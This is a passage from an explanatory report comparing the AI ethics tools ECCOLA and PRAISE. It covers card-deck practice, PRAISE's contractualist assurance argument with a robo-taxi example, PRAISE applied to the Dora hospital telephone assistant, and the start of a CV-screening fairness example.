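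Later trials brought smaller changes. Two members of a blockchain project used an adapted deck alongside Scrum, and the makers then added the space for notes, the themes and more material on stakeholders. Companies that took up ECCOLA in 2020 gave feedback on the layout and wording. In response, the makers numbered the items on each card and rewrote some examples to depend less on current events. The 2021 article describes the seventh version.

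Feedback like this is good evidence of which cards confuse people, but weaker evidence of which cards they need. The students made least use of the cards on accountability and other principles specific to AI ethics, and the deck's makers suspected that the students found these cards difficult or irrelevant. If the cards were difficult, better wording could help. But if the students were wrong to think them irrelevant, a modular deck made it easier to leave them out again.

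### Cards that a team leaves out

Vakkuri and colleagues acknowledge this problem, saying they do not know whether users make informed decisions about which cards to exclude, or whether requiring teams to go through every card would lead them to consider ethics more. The student trials suggest that many teams would ignore such a rule. But a team that may discard any card can discard the one it most needs, and is most likely to do so when it has not noticed the problem that card covers. The council's developers saw importing old repair records as a chore, so they could easily have left out the card on data quality that week.

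Something similar may have happened at the harbour. The people responsible for the passenger system chose five cards for their workshop: traceability, privacy and data, system security, system safety and auditability. None came from the fairness theme, even though Halme and colleagues name bias, along with privacy, as a critical ethical challenge for such systems. The subject came up anyway, as the story about the data analyst shows. A team can still discuss a topic without its card, but only if somebody raises it unprompted.

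Members of the Jyväskylä group proposed a safeguard in *A Deployment Model to Extend Ethically Aligned AI Implementation Method ECCOLA* (Antikainen, Agbese and colleagues, 2021). Everyone with an interest in the product, including people outside development such as compliance staff, gets 21 tokens and spreads them over the cards according to how much each card matters for the finished product. The totals set the priorities. Later, everyone rates how well the team has covered each card on a scale of 1 to 5, and a chart shows averages of 4 or more in green and averages below 3 in red.

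This brings more people into the choice and makes it harder to drop a card quietly, but the scoring can hide a minority view. Suppose five people take part, so that the average card receives five tokens. The tenants' representative puts four tokens on a fairness card and the other four put none, so its total is below average. To measure disagreement, Antikainen and colleagues count the people whose number of tokens differs from the median by more than one. Here the median is zero and only one person differs, so the card appears to have near-unanimous low priority, even though the only person who knows what it is like to wait for a repair gave it four tokens. Antikainen and colleagues describe the model as conceptual and say it still needs case studies.

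As simpler precautions, a team can read through the discarded cards every third sprint, which takes a few minutes, and let somebody outside the team put one card back without having to justify it. For the council, that person could be the housing officer or a tenant. The extra card will sometimes waste ten minutes, but catching an omission that the developers could not see is worth the time.

### Signs that the deck is not working

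A team can hold card sessions for months and get little from them. Anyone can see some signs of this in the cards and the backlog, although each can have an innocent explanation.

| Sign | Possible innocent explanation | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The cards are blank | The team keeps its notes elsewhere | Ask to see the notes from the last two sprints |
| There are notes but no backlog items | The concerns needed no change | Look for a reason beside each "no action" |
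| The same cards appear every sprint | The work has hardly changed | Compare the cards with the sprint's tasks |
| Every excluded card has the same reason | The team excluded them as a group | Ask what would make each card relevant again |
| Acceptance criteria contain words like "clear" or "fair" and no test | The team has described the test elsewhere | Ask what result would count as a failure |
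| Ethical stories stay at the bottom of the backlog | Other work really is more urgent | Count the sprints each has waited, and ask the product owner why |

The quickest check is to pick one note at random and trace what happened to it. In the council's case, the note about the meaningless score led to a user story and then to a test with 20 tenants. The test failed, and the team changed the wording on the screen. If a note led to no further action, the product owner should be able to say who decided that.

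## Building an ethics assurance case with PRAISE

A team using PRAISE begins with the claim it hopes to defend and works out what would have to be true for that claim to hold. Much of the work goes into three tables, which Porter and colleagues call matrices. The tables show who benefits from the system, who still bears risk after the team has done what it can, and who loses some control over their own life. The team and the people in the tables then decide together whether the whole arrangement is fair enough to go ahead.

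### The top claim and reasonable rejection

PRAISE's top claim is that using the system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable in its intended context. Porter and colleagues made the claim about use because they wanted it to cover both systems built unethically, which nobody can use acceptably, and well-built systems that people misuse.

Under PRAISE, a deployment is acceptable if the affected stakeholders could not reasonably reject the decision to go ahead. An affected stakeholder is anyone who gains from the system, bears risk from it or loses control because of it, so a pedestrian who never takes a robo-taxi counts. Because anyone can object to anything, the team only has to show that no objection would be reasonable. A survey in which 95% of residents liked the robo-taxis would not be enough, because the other 5% might have a reasonable objection.

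The idea comes from the philosopher T. M. Scanlon. In his theory, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, an act is wrong if any set of rules that nobody could reasonably reject would forbid it. People judge whether an objection is reasonable by comparing burdens. Suppose a tenant complains that the council's repair system put her dripping tap behind a neighbour's gas leak. Waiting does burden her, but any ranking that put her first would burden the neighbour more, so she will withdraw the objection if she is reasonable.

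Scanlon compares individuals one at a time, so many small gains cannot add up to outweigh one person's large loss. Imagine that robo-taxis saved 50,000 passengers a pound a week each but put one taxi driver out of work. A utilitarian, who seeks the greatest total well-being, might add up the savings and approve. Scanlon would compare the driver's loss with what any single passenger would lose without the service, and the driver would have the stronger complaint. People can also object to disrespect. If the operator refused to serve certain streets because of the residents' ethnicity, those residents could reject the service even if they rarely took taxis.

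Porter and colleagues considered a better-known alternative, John Rawls's "veil of ignorance". Rawls has people choose principles without knowing who they will turn out to be. Since each of them could end up as anyone, even a selfish person has a motive to look after everybody. This is hard to do in a real meeting because participants know their own positions, such as owning the robo-taxi company. Porter and colleagues think it more realistic to let people keep their own interests in view and hold them to a shared aim of reaching a conclusion that others with the same aim could not reject. They admit that this is also a fiction, since people do not always act from moral motives. They therefore want the most vulnerable groups to be well represented and an independent person, such as an ethicist, to keep the discussion focused on the shared aim.

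PRAISE departs from Scanlon by listing groups in its matrices, whereas Scanlon counts only the complaints of individuals. A row labelled "passengers" can look acceptable even though one passenger in fifty uses a wheelchair and cannot get into the car. The team has to split a group whenever the system treats some of its members differently.

### Describing the service

In the finished diagram, an argument about justice sits directly under the top claim and rests on three others, about benefit, harm and autonomy. The team builds those three first, because it can't judge whether a distribution is fair until it knows what is being distributed.

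The assurance case starts with a description of the system, its use and its context. Porter and colleagues imagine a robo-taxi service that takes passengers from a city's main railway station to places within an area five miles wide. The team writes down this purpose and pattern of use, then describes the vehicle, which senses its surroundings, interprets them, decides what to do and acts without a human driver. Finally, the team describes the context, including the usual flow of traffic and pedestrians, the people who live in the area and the limits of the service. Engineers call these limits the operational design domain, meaning the conditions in which the vehicle can operate, including weather and time of day.

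A vague description weakens every part of the case that relies on it. If the team wrote only "a city centre", it could test the cars on weekday mornings and then run them at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, when some pedestrians are drunk. The team also needs to describe the local population as carefully as it maps the area. A school for blind children, for example, would change which tests the team needed, because drivers and pedestrians often rely on seeing each other.

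### Benefits and risks for each group

The team then lists the groups that might benefit. Porter and colleagues name six: passengers, other people in the area such as pedestrians and residents, the workers who build and run the service, the manufacturer, the operator and the city council. Passengers might get around more easily and pay less. Pedestrians and residents might have safer streets and cleaner air. The manufacturer and operator would mostly benefit financially, and the council might run its transport more cheaply.

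For every benefit, the team supports separate claims about its kind, likelihood and impact. Cheaper travel, for instance, is a financial benefit. The team supports the claim about its likelihood with evidence, such as the fares in a trial. Its impact is how much it matters to the people who receive it, which the team can only find out by asking them. Saving three pounds may matter much more to a hospital cleaner going home after the last bus than to a business traveller.

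The team must also monitor each benefit for as long as the service runs. Porter and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's warning that "real risks cannot be traded for hypothetical benefits". An operator that promises cleaner air should therefore have test evidence for that claim before launch and measure the air afterwards.

The argument about harm has the same structure, with severity in place of impact. It covers crashes and many other harms. Passengers and pedestrians might feel anxious around the cars, and the cameras will film people who never agreed to it. If the developers trained the vehicle on images that poorly represent the local population, it may detect some pedestrians less reliably than others. Taxi drivers may lose work, suppliers may exploit workers, and training the software takes energy. The companies also face legal and financial risks.

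The team does not have to eliminate every risk. Porter and colleagues accept that exposing people to some danger can be justified if the danger is small and improbable, if those people benefit, or if the benefits are overriding, as they may be in urgent medical treatment. The second matrix records the residual risk, which is whatever remains after the team has reduced a risk.

Judging such risks by what people could reject raises a philosophical problem. With enough journeys, a robo-taxi will probably kill somebody. In hindsight, the victim has lost far more than any passenger gained and seems to have a decisive complaint. That reasoning would rule out robo-taxis, ordinary cars and nearly everything else people do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that most contractualists, including Scanlon himself, now judge risky activities at least partly by the prospects each person faces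 beforehand. A PRAISE team does much the same when it enters a likelihood in the matrix before launch. If robo-taxis expose a pedestrian to a one-in-a-million chance of injury but reduce the danger from ordinary traffic by more than that, the pedestrian has little to complain of beforehand, even though one such pedestrian may be hurt.

The number of claims grows quickly. If six groups have three benefits each, there are 18 benefits, and each needs four supported claims, covering its kind, likelihood, impact and monitoring. That makes 72 claims, not counting any about risks. A team can reuse evidence between claims, but it should expect this part to take most of its time.

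### Five claims about autonomy

The third matrix covers people whose control over their own lives the system might reduce. They are mainly those close to it: passengers, pedestrians, residents, other road users and some of the workers who produce it. The team has to support five claims for each of these groups:

1. The system does not unduly nudge or coerce them. A taxi that always suggested a drop-off beside a shopping centre, because the centre paid for the custom, would fail.
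2. It does not deceive or misinform them. The app must not promise a car in two minutes when the nearest is ten minutes away.
3. It acts on reasons they would endorse. Porter and colleagues give the example of a woman or man riding alone at night who would not want the car to pick up a drunken stag party, however efficient the shared trip.
4. They can give informed consent, which means having both the relevant information and a real chance to agree or opt out.
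5. They have physical control. Somebody must be able to stop the car, or get out of its way, if it malfunctions.

The first four protect people's ability to reason for themselves, and the last protects their ability to act. For the third, the team has to talk to people while the service is still a concept, when it is easy to change what the car takes into account. People may disagree; the stag party, for example, would presumably like a lift. Porter and colleagues leave such conflicts for later work, assuming that people's reasons should be good ones as far as possible.

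Consent is the hardest claim to support on a public street, because pedestrians cannot avoid the cars without staying indoors, whereas a passenger can read the terms and take the bus instead. Porter and colleagues think it acceptable for a trustworthy regulator to consent on pedestrians' behalf. This solves the practical problem, but a pedestrian who distrusts the regulator has not consented. A team that relies on the regulator's consent should at least record what the regulator knew and whom it consulted.

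People have physical control only if they can reach the controls and have the time, knowledge and skill to intervene, so a red button is not enough. A passenger who looks up from her phone a second before a collision has none of these. It may be safer for the car to stop by itself and only then hand over control to the passenger or a remote operator. Stopping first also protects the passenger from blame for an accident she could not have prevented.

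Porter and colleagues leave open what makes a restriction "undue". The team can use all five claims to identify possible restrictions, then return to the doubtful restrictions when it considers justice.

### Transparency and Grice's four tests

Nobody can check these claims without information, so transparency supports all the other arguments. Porter and colleagues distinguish transparency about the machine, such as why a car braked, from transparency about the human decisions behind it, such as why the developers chose one set of training images over another. They do not make transparency a fifth core principle, because openness can do harm. A company can hide an awkward fact in a thousand pages of documents, personal details can help someone manipulate the person they describe, and some disclosures make a system easier to attack.

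To judge whether information is good enough, they borrow four maxims that the philosopher Paul Grice proposed for cooperative conversation. Suppose heavy rain is blinding a robo-taxi's sensors and the car has to alert a remote operator:

| Test | A message that fails |
|---|---|
| **Quantity:** the right amount of information | Every sensor reading from the last ten minutes |
| **Quality:** the information is true | "All sensors normal" |
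| **Relevance:** it bears on what the person has to decide | The battery level |
| **Manner:** the person can understand and use it | An error code that only the manufacturer can read |

A good message would explain that if the sensors keep getting worse, the operator must take over or the car will make an emergency stop. Without such a message, the team could hardly claim that the operator has physical control.

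The same tests apply to human decisions. If the fleet repeatedly failed to hand over control at certain junctions, investigators would need to know whether the developers had added or changed training data that might explain it, but not the whole history of the project. A pedestrian who had nearly been hit would probably need a short account of what went wrong and whom to contact. Porter and colleagues acknowledge that making information visible does not ensure that people with different backgrounds understand it, and that nobody has yet worked out how to determine the "right amount".

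### The three steps to justice

Once the matrices are complete, the team considers them together and must support the claim that benefits, residual risks and restrictions on autonomy are distributed equitably across everyone affected. Porter and colleagues use "equitable", as distinct from "equal", to describe a distribution that takes account of existing injustices and differences between groups and tries to treat people fairly in light of them.

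#### Removing problematic role combinations

The team first looks along each row for combinations of roles that nobody should have to accept. The idea comes from Hansson (2018), in *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)*, who sorts people according to whether they are exposed to a risk, benefit from it or make the decision about it. Porter and colleagues adapt this into three rules:

- No group may bear only risk.
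- A group that bears risk for a minimal benefit must receive compensation.
- No group that bears risk may also have its autonomy unduly restricted.

If a row breaks a rule, the team changes the system, its surroundings or the way people use it. If no change removes the problem, the working assumption is that nobody should deploy the system.

This is stricter than some versions of contractualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses Jeb, an Amish farmer who rejects modern life and lives under a flight path. He gets nothing from air travel, and debris from a plane kills him. A defender of flying can reply that Jeb benefits from a broader rule, under which everyone may live as they choose even if this puts others at slight risk. A PRAISE team cannot easily use that reply, because it has to justify a particular service. It would have to find some benefit for Jeb or compensate him,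 and compensating him may be hard because he wants nothing the modern world offers.

Porter and colleagues adapted Hansson's roles by replacing the decision-maker with the person whose autonomy is at risk, so the matrices have no column for who decides. Adding one would be sensible, because a company that makes the decision and profits from it, but bears none of the danger, has an obvious reason to underestimate that danger.

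#### Checking existing inequalities

A service that passes all three rules can still entrench disadvantages that people already have, so the team checks for this next. Porter and colleagues give two examples. The service might make travel more convenient for passengers as a whole but not help disabled passengers, because the cars are inaccessible to them. Or it might displace cheaper transport, so that residents on low incomes have to go further to find a fare they can afford.

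Somebody needs to know what poorer residents use now, how much they pay and what would happen to those services if they lost the station trade, because the matrices alone will not reveal the second problem. As in the previous step, the answers may lead to changes in the cars, the streets or the terms of the service.

#### Seeking reflective equilibrium

In the last step, specialists from several disciplines meet with the affected groups, or representatives those groups trust, and try to agree on the distribution that remains. Having set aside Rawls's veil of ignorance, Porter and colleagues base this step on another of his ideas, reflective equilibrium, which he used to work out principles of justice. The participants use it to settle the trade-offs in one project.

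The group moves back and forth between their intuitions about what is wrong, ethical principles (including ones outside PRAISE) and technical, financial and legal facts. For example, a resident might feel uneasy about robo-taxis waiting for customers outside a primary school. Somebody proposes the principle that children should never bear risk for the convenience of adults. A teacher points out that this would also ban parents from driving past, which nobody wants. They narrow the principle to avoidable risk, and an engineer confirms that the cars could wait two streets away at little cost. They move the waiting area, and they now have a principle that explains the resident's unease and that everyone can accept.

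The group reaches equilibrium when everyone can endorse the result without making an unpalatable compromise or asking for further changes. In the robo-taxi example, Porter and colleagues suggest that agreement might depend on several conditions. The council would publish air quality measurements and reconsider the service if air quality fell below an agreed level. The operator and developers would guarantee passengers' privacy. Planners would alter parts of the area for vulnerable pedestrians, and taxi drivers would get retraining or other work.

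Agreement between the parties is still an imperfect test of whether an outcome is acceptable. A drivers' representative worn down by a fourth evening meeting might accept a poor offer that her members could reasonably reject, and an operator might block a fair one. The written case should therefore record why the parties agreed, not just that they did, so that a reader who was not in the room can judge whether a party gave way to an argument or to pressure.

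### A small matrix and one adjustment

The following matrix is invented and covers only three groups. The city has 100 taxi drivers, who each take in £600 a week, including £200 from passengers at the station. The team expects each driver to lose £150 of that £200 to robo-taxis. A ride that costs £14 with a human driver would cost £6 in a robo-taxi.

| Group | Benefits | Residual risks | Restrictions on autonomy |
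|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers | Cheaper rides: very likely, large for people who travel late | Injury in a crash: very unlikely, severe | Cannot choose the route, but can stop the car |
| Pedestrians | Fewer collisions: likely, large | Injury: very unlikely, severe. Filming by the cars: certain, minor once the software blurs faces | Cannot opt out of filming. A regulator has agreed to it for them |
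| Taxi drivers | None | Loss of £150 a week: likely, severe | No more than for other road users |

The case fails immediately because the taxi drivers bear only risk. The operator offers them a free course in software testing, but their representative finds that only six of the 100 would take it, so the other 94 would still have no benefit to offset their risk.

The check for inequality reveals another problem. Wheelchair users cannot board a robo-taxi without help, and there is nobody in the car to help them, so they would keep paying £14 while everyone else paid £6.

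The drivers' representative notices that her members help people in and out of cars every day. She proposes that human drivers take all passengers who need assistance, at the robo-taxi fare, and that the operator pay each driver a guaranteed £130 a week for the work. The operator agrees and raises the fare to £6.50 to cover part of the cost.

Each driver's expected loss falls from £150 a week to £20. The drivers now have a secure income from the service, and wheelchair users pay the same fare as everybody else. The passenger with most to gain is a hospital cleaner who takes a taxi home from the station four nights a week. She would have saved £32 under the first plan, far less than any driver lost. She now saves £30, which is more than a driver loses, so a driver would now find it much harder to insist that the service should not run.

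This is harder but still possible, because £20 may matter more to a driver in debt than £30 does to the cleaner. The change also adds an entry to the last column, because each driver would depend for more than a fifth of his takings on a competitor that could cancel the arrangement. The representative therefore asks for a contract of at least five years, and the operator signs one. The contract becomes evidence in the case, and the council agrees to check the drivers' takings every six months. If takings have fallen further than the team predicted, the group will meet again.

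### What the pattern leaves open

Porter and colleagues describe a conceptual model but do not explain how to carry out the analysis at each stage. They regard measurement as the model's main practical limitation. There are no settled measures for non-financial benefits, for harms such as anxiety or loss of privacy, or for restrictions on autonomy, and no agreed level at which any of these becomes tolerable. Baselines may also be missing. A team that wanted to show that robo-taxis had not made pedestrians more anxious would need to know how anxious they were before, and few cities have collected that data.

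They advise recording the uncertainty in the matrices and taking it into account in the discussion. That is honest, but it does not make the entries comparable. In the invented matrix, "£150 a week" is a forecast that somebody can check against the drivers' accounts, whereas "minor" is somebody's opinion about filming. A group under pressure to finish may give more attention to the losses it can count. It could then give the pedestrians' privacy less weight than the drivers' losses simply because nobody had put a figure on it.

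The robo-taxi example also does not separate the safety of one vehicle from the safety of traffic as a whole, as Porter and colleagues note. Twenty cars could each stop correctly for an obstacle and together block an ambulance.

The scope of the case is also open. A team could include people in the supply chain, such as those who label images for training the software, make the chips or mine the minerals. It could also include people who will be living near the station in ten years, or generations not yet born. Porter and colleagues understand the temptation to keep a case manageable, but warn that a narrow scope can become "wilful myopia", in which a system passes even though it depends on serious harm to people the team didn't list.

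Scanlon's theory does not set a convenient limit on whom a team must consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that it can cover people who do not exist yet, because it relies on whether people could reasonably reject a principle, not on actual bargaining. Somebody would have to speak for those people in the meeting. A team can make its choice of whom to consider easier to challenge by listing the groups it left out and the reason for each, much as ECCOLA users record why they set cards aside. An entry such as "We excluded the miners because we could not find out who supplies the cobalt" at least gives a reader a specific reason to question.

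### PRAISE in York's current guidance

The Centre for Assuring Autonomy at York still presents the method in much the same form. Its *Principles-Based Ethics Assurance (PRAISE)* keeps the four principles, supported by transparency, and the demanding definition of acceptability, and repeats the suggestion that PRAISE could become a "gold standard" for ethics assurance. The centre has supplemented the original article with a short guidance brochure for newcomers.

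PRAISE is no longer meant to be used alone. In March 2025 the Centre for Assuring Autonomy (2025) launched the BIG argument, a way of building a safety case for a whole AI system. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded, meaning that the case weighs safety alongside other ethical issues, joins social and technical questions, and builds on established safety practice. According to the centre's *The BIG Argument*, it combines PRAISE with two engineering methods: SACE, for autonomous systems in complex environments, and AMLAS, for the machine-learning components inside them. The centre intends the combination to cover frontier and general-purpose AI models as well as robots and vehicles.

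For the robo-taxi team, this would add some of the detail that PRAISE lacks. AMLAS deals with evidence such as tests of how reliably the car detects pedestrians and records of where its training images came from. The team could use this evidence to support its claims about the risk to pedestrians, instead of inventing its own approach. Porter and colleagues had already pointed to AMLAS for this purpose. The engineering methods help much less with a taxi driver's lost income or a resident's sense that cameras are following her, which are the hardest entries to measure in PRAISE.

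When they published the pattern, Porter and colleagues said that the next step was to try it on real systems. In *Ethics in conversation*, Kaas, Porter and Lim (2023) tried it on an AI assistant that telephones hospital patients.

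## PRAISE applied to an AI telephone assistant in hospitals

Ufonia, an Oxford company, built the assistant, Dora, to take over routine clinical phone calls. Its best-tested use is checking on patients three or four weeks after cataract surgery. Dora rings a landline or mobile, so patients need no app. It asks about redness, pain, problems with vision, flashing lights and floaters (drifting specks), then recommends either discharge or a review by a clinician. Twelve NHS trusts, the public bodies that run hospitals in England, had commissioned it by 2023.

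Kaas and colleagues were therefore assessing a product that hospitals already used. They say a team would normally make the argument before deployment and review it afterwards. Starting late made it harder to change the design but gave them evidence from real patients.

### How well Dora performed

The main evidence came from a trial in London and Oxford, which Kaas and colleagues cited before its publication. An ophthalmologist (a specialist eye doctor) supervised each call and decided independently whether the patient needed a review. Dora recommended a review for 60 of the 64 patients the ophthalmologists wanted to see again (a sensitivity of 94%) and discharge for 113 of the 131 they would have discharged (a specificity of 86%). A clinician rang back the four patients Dora missed and found that none needed further review.

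Kaas and colleagues also cite a review of 1,015 calls in ordinary use. Patients answered and completed 742 of them, and 445 of those patients (60%) no longer needed an appointment with a clinician. Those 445 make up 44% of all the calls, which is a more useful figure for a hospital planning its clinics.

*Accuracy and safety of an autonomous artificial intelligence clinical assistant*, the full trial report by Meinert, Milne-Ives and colleagues (2024), shows the limits of these results. The trial excluded people who had cognitive difficulties, impaired hearing or limited English. None of the participants had a detached retina or endophthalmitis, a severe infection inside the eye, so the trial could not show whether Dora would detect either. Dora also detected only two thirds of the vision problems that the ophthalmologists identified, partly because patients struggled to describe a subtle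 change in answer to a yes-or-no question. Ufonia later updated that feature.

An assurance case should state these limits in the context beside the claim. The 94% supports a claim about fluent English speakers after uncomplicated surgery, but provides little evidence about patients who are deaf or speak mainly Bengali. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Cataract Care* calls telephone follow-up the best-supported use of AI after cataract surgery, citing this trial as the evidence. It adds that the results do not justify replacing conventional visits everywhere.

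### Four workshops and the people missing from them

Six people wrote the ethics case, three from York and three from Ufonia. They held four workshops, each on different modules of the argument, and used PRAISE's detailed claims to structure the discussion. In the transparency workshop, held before the one on justice, they looked for unstated assumptions in what they had said so far. One assumption was that a consistent service would make patients healthier. They also gathered evidence for their earlier claims where they could, including a study of what patients thought of Dora and an economic analysis.

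Patient representatives, frontline clinicians, hospital managers and regulators had not yet taken part. Kaas and colleagues planned further workshops with them and called their results interim.

The developer therefore helped to write the ethical assessment of its own product, which is a conflict of interest. Ufonia's staff also knew things an outsider would have had to ask about, such as what happens to a patient's details between the hospital and the call. Two of them, Aisling Higham and Ernest Lim, are ophthalmologists, so the group had clinical experience, but a doctor who helps to develop Dora is in a different position from one whose hospital tells her to use it. Higham and Lim had also supervised the calls in the trial and made the decisions that the researchers compared with Dora's. They did so without seeing Dora's decisions, which reduced the risk of bias, but the trial and the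 ethics case still relied partly on the same two people.

### Benefits, risks and control

The workshops also covered hospitals and Ufonia itself, but the most important entries concern patients and clinicians:

| | Patients | Frontline clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefits** | Consistent checks, convenience and no travel costs. Some patients felt that Dora removed human prejudice | More time for skilled work and fewer repetitive calls, which might reduce burnout |
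| **Risks** | A missed complication, difficulty expressing themselves, biased language processing, loss of private data | Less practice for trainees, a workload of only difficult cases, unclear legal liability |
| **Restrictions on autonomy** | May change how they speak to suit Dora. Can hang up, but have limited scope for informed consent | The hospital decides whether to use Dora, and it is hard to intervene once the calls start |

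The entries for patients had better support. In one survey, 170 patients with an average age of 76 gave Dora a median score of 9 out of 10 when asked whether they would recommend it. Patients who could not use Dora might also benefit. After one cataract service introduced it, the usual time to follow-up fell from six weeks to a target of three to four weeks because the service had more capacity.

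By taking the easy calls, Dora could either help or harm clinicians. A doctor may have time to train and feel less worn out, or she may spend the whole day on complications and burn out sooner. Kaas and colleagues could not tell which was more likely, because it depends largely on how the hospital uses the time it saves. For example, a manager could turn the benefit into a harm by filling every free hour with more appointments.

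### From consent to blame

The finding about clinicians began in the autonomy module, with the claims that people can consent to the system and physically intervene in it. Individual clinicians generally could not consent, because their hospitals made the decision for them. They had some control before Ufonia received the list of patients, but less afterwards. Dora can ring all 80 patients on a clinic's list at once, so a doctor cannot listen to every call. The hospital could have Dora make one call at a time so that somebody could step in, but it would lose much of the benefit of automation.

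PRAISE rules out only undue restrictions. Clinicians in the NHS already follow many procedures that their department, region or national health service has chosen, and Dora might be no worse than these. Kaas and colleagues left the question open for the later workshops.

They had also recorded a legal risk to clinicians. If Dora clears a patient, a doctor accepts the recommendation, and the patient loses some of her sight, the doctor might be liable for following bad advice. The doctor might also be liable for overruling a correct recommendation, and nobody could say in advance whether she would be liable in either case.

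Together, these entries describe a doctor who has little control over the system but may take the blame when it fails. Kaas and colleagues call this a "moral crumple zone", a term from the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, the doctor would absorb blame that might otherwise fall on the hospital or Ufonia.

The group took this problem into the justice workshop. They first checked for combinations of roles that nobody should have to accept, and found no clear case. But that finding depended on the restrictions on clinicians not being undue, a question the group had not settled. If the restrictions were undue, clinicians would bear risk without proper control, and under PRAISE's rules nobody should deploy Dora until that changed.

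The group next considered existing inequalities. Hospitals choose Dora and save money, and Ufonia earns money from it, while frontline clinicians have little say and may carry the responsibility. The group concluded that Dora might worsen this imbalance, but could also give clinicians more independence if they actually got time for skilled work.

Finally, they suggested adjustments to make the arrangement fairer. Hospitals could clarify who is responsible for what, support their clinicians properly and give them opportunities to develop their skills. Hospitals and Ufonia could also press for legislation on a clinician's duties when AI is involved. These measures might distribute blame more fairly, but they would do little about the lack of control that first raised the problem. Letting a department's clinicians vote on whether to keep Dora after six months would address it more directly.

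The group also proposed that hospitals could offer a call from a person instead, or a number to ring with any worries, to patients who are isolated or have more complicated needs. Meinert and colleagues interviewed one autistic participant who "was extremely distressed by the whole experience", partly because they had no chance to ask relevant questions, which a human caller could have answered.

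### Testing the case against three signs of success

Porter and colleagues named three early signs that PRAISE works: teams can put it into practice, it covers the concerns existing tools deal with while also helping people notice issues other methods would miss, and using it leads to concrete adjustments that distribute a system's effects more fairly.

The Dora case partly meets the first. The group worked through the modules in four workshops but found the pattern hard to apply. They left out environmental damage to limit the scope, and they had no common scale for comparing harms such as damage to a patient's health and a trainee's lost practice. The pattern's last step also requires the affected groups, who had not yet taken part. All three York authors, Marten Kaas, Zoe Porter and Ibrahim Habli, had helped to create PRAISE, so the case does not show that a developer could use it without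 their help.

It arguably meets the second. Dora already had to comply with medical device rules and, in most hospitals, two NHS standards for clinical safety. Ufonia had also analysed how the system could fail. But Kaas and colleagues found that earlier work had considered the risks to patients, hospitals and Ufonia more extensively than those to clinicians. They believe the problem of clinicians' autonomy might otherwise have gone unnoticed.

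But nobody assessed Dora with another ethics tool for comparison. One of ECCOLA's cards on oversight and accountability might have started the same discussion. Porter and Habli had also co-written a paper warning that clinicians could become "liability sinks" for AI, so they might well have raised the subject even without an argument pattern.

The third sign requires evidence that somebody made an adjustment and that the people it was for were better off. The group proposed adjustments but reported no resulting changes to Dora or to any hospital's procedures. Some proposals were concrete enough to act on. For example, a hospital could set up a phone number within a week and count how many isolated patients used it, but neither Ufonia nor a hospital could pass the proposed legislation.

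Porter and colleagues also suggest testing, over the longer term, whether people welcome and adopt systems more readily when they have ethics cases. Dora's later growth cannot answer this on its own, because Dora was already in use in 12 trusts and the test needs a comparison with similar products that have no ethics case.

### Dora and PRAISE in 2025 and 2026

York's PRAISE page lists no final paper to follow the interim one. In August 2026, the Centre for Assuring Autonomy still listed Dora as its only example of "PRAISE in action" and referred readers to the 2023 study. PRAISE's real-world record is therefore still limited to one unfinished case.

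According to *Ufonia*, a June 2025 profile by SBRI Healthcare, Dora was active in 16 NHS trusts and regions and had carried out over 75,000 consultations. Its uses had grown to include sorting gynaecology patients by need and managing fractures caused by fragile bones.

The best candidate for a change that followed the workshops is the addition of more languages. Kaas and colleagues had warned that patients whose first language was not English might get worse care. In July 2025, the University of York's *AI Trial Expands Patient Access with Multilingual Clinical Consultations* (2025) announced a trial of Dora in ten other languages with 800 cataract patients at Moorfields Eye Hospital in London. All of them will still have their usual in-person appointment. York's safety researchers are taking part, but the announcement does not mention PRAISE, and Ufonia had an obvious reason to add languages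 anyway, since the first trial had excluded everyone who was not fluent in English.

*Multilingual Voice AI for Postoperative Cataract Follow-Up in Turkish Speaking Patients* (Sevgi, Ong and colleagues, 2026), written before the trial, reports on a two-hour discussion with seven Turkish speakers. Dora's current English calls follow a rule-based dialogue. The multilingual version will use a large language model for the conversation, but fixed rules will still produce the recommendation and clinicians will still decide what happens next.

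The seven participants were open to the idea, but on conditions. They worried about scams and wanted proof that a call was genuine, such as Dora stating their hospital number. They also liked the prospect of discussing their health without a relative or interpreter listening. The lists of patient risks and benefits that Kaas and colleagues published from the workshops include neither the risk of scams nor this privacy benefit. The participants raised both in one afternoon, but seven people recruited through one charity cannot speak for all patients.

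Ufonia has also continued to study safety, including in *When Patients Cut In* (Ellis, Hazel and colleagues, 2026), a study with Newcastle University of what happens when patients interrupt. In 20 of 35 real cataract calls, the patient and the voice agent talked over each other during a part of the call that mattered for safety. The researchers then tested four language models in simulated calls. In one test, the patient asked about sensitivity to light and changed the subject before the model had finished answering. None of the four models gave the complete advice in any of the 30 attempts. Such abrupt interruptions were rare in the real calls, and the simulations did not test Dora itself.

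In other tests, the words "sorry to interrupt" changed the rate at which some models returned to the missing content by tens of percentage points, and made one model worse at doing so. Kaas and colleagues had noted that patients might adjust how they spoke to Dora, and treated this as a mild nudge. Ellis and colleagues' results suggest that, with some models, how politely a patient speaks could also affect whether she hears when to seek urgent help. A developer can measure that risk by repeating a simulated call with different wording, but simulated calls cannot show whom a hospital would blame for a mistake.

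## How the two tools handle fairness, accountability and privacy

ECCOLA and PRAISE both touch on all three values, though often under unexpected headings. A team worried about biased data may get more from ECCOLA's data cards than from its fairness cards. PRAISE splits fairness between two principles and has no accountability principle. With either tool, the team has to decide how much inequality to accept and how long to keep people's data.

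Suppose a logistics company is building software to screen CVs for depot manager jobs. The software scores each CV and shortlists everyone above a set mark. In a test on 300 applications, it shortlists 60 of the 200 men (30%) and 18 of the 100 women (18%), so a woman's chance is 0.6 times a man's. If the software treated men and women alike, a gap that large would occur by chance only about 3% of the time. The company also plans to keep the 222 rejected CVs for two years.

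### Fairness

A team using ECCOLA to address fairness first has to find the right cards. Vakkuri and colleagues' summary table lists fairness as cards 10 and 11, but Agbese, Alanen and colleagues (2023) give the titles of all 21 cards in *Governance in Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems*, and cards 10 and 11 are human agency and human oversight. In *Governance of Ethical and Trustworthy AI Systems*, Agbese, Alanen and colleagues (2021) put fairness at card 14, on accessibility, and card 15, on stakeholder participation. Their list also confirms that the summary table swapped the data theme with safety and security.

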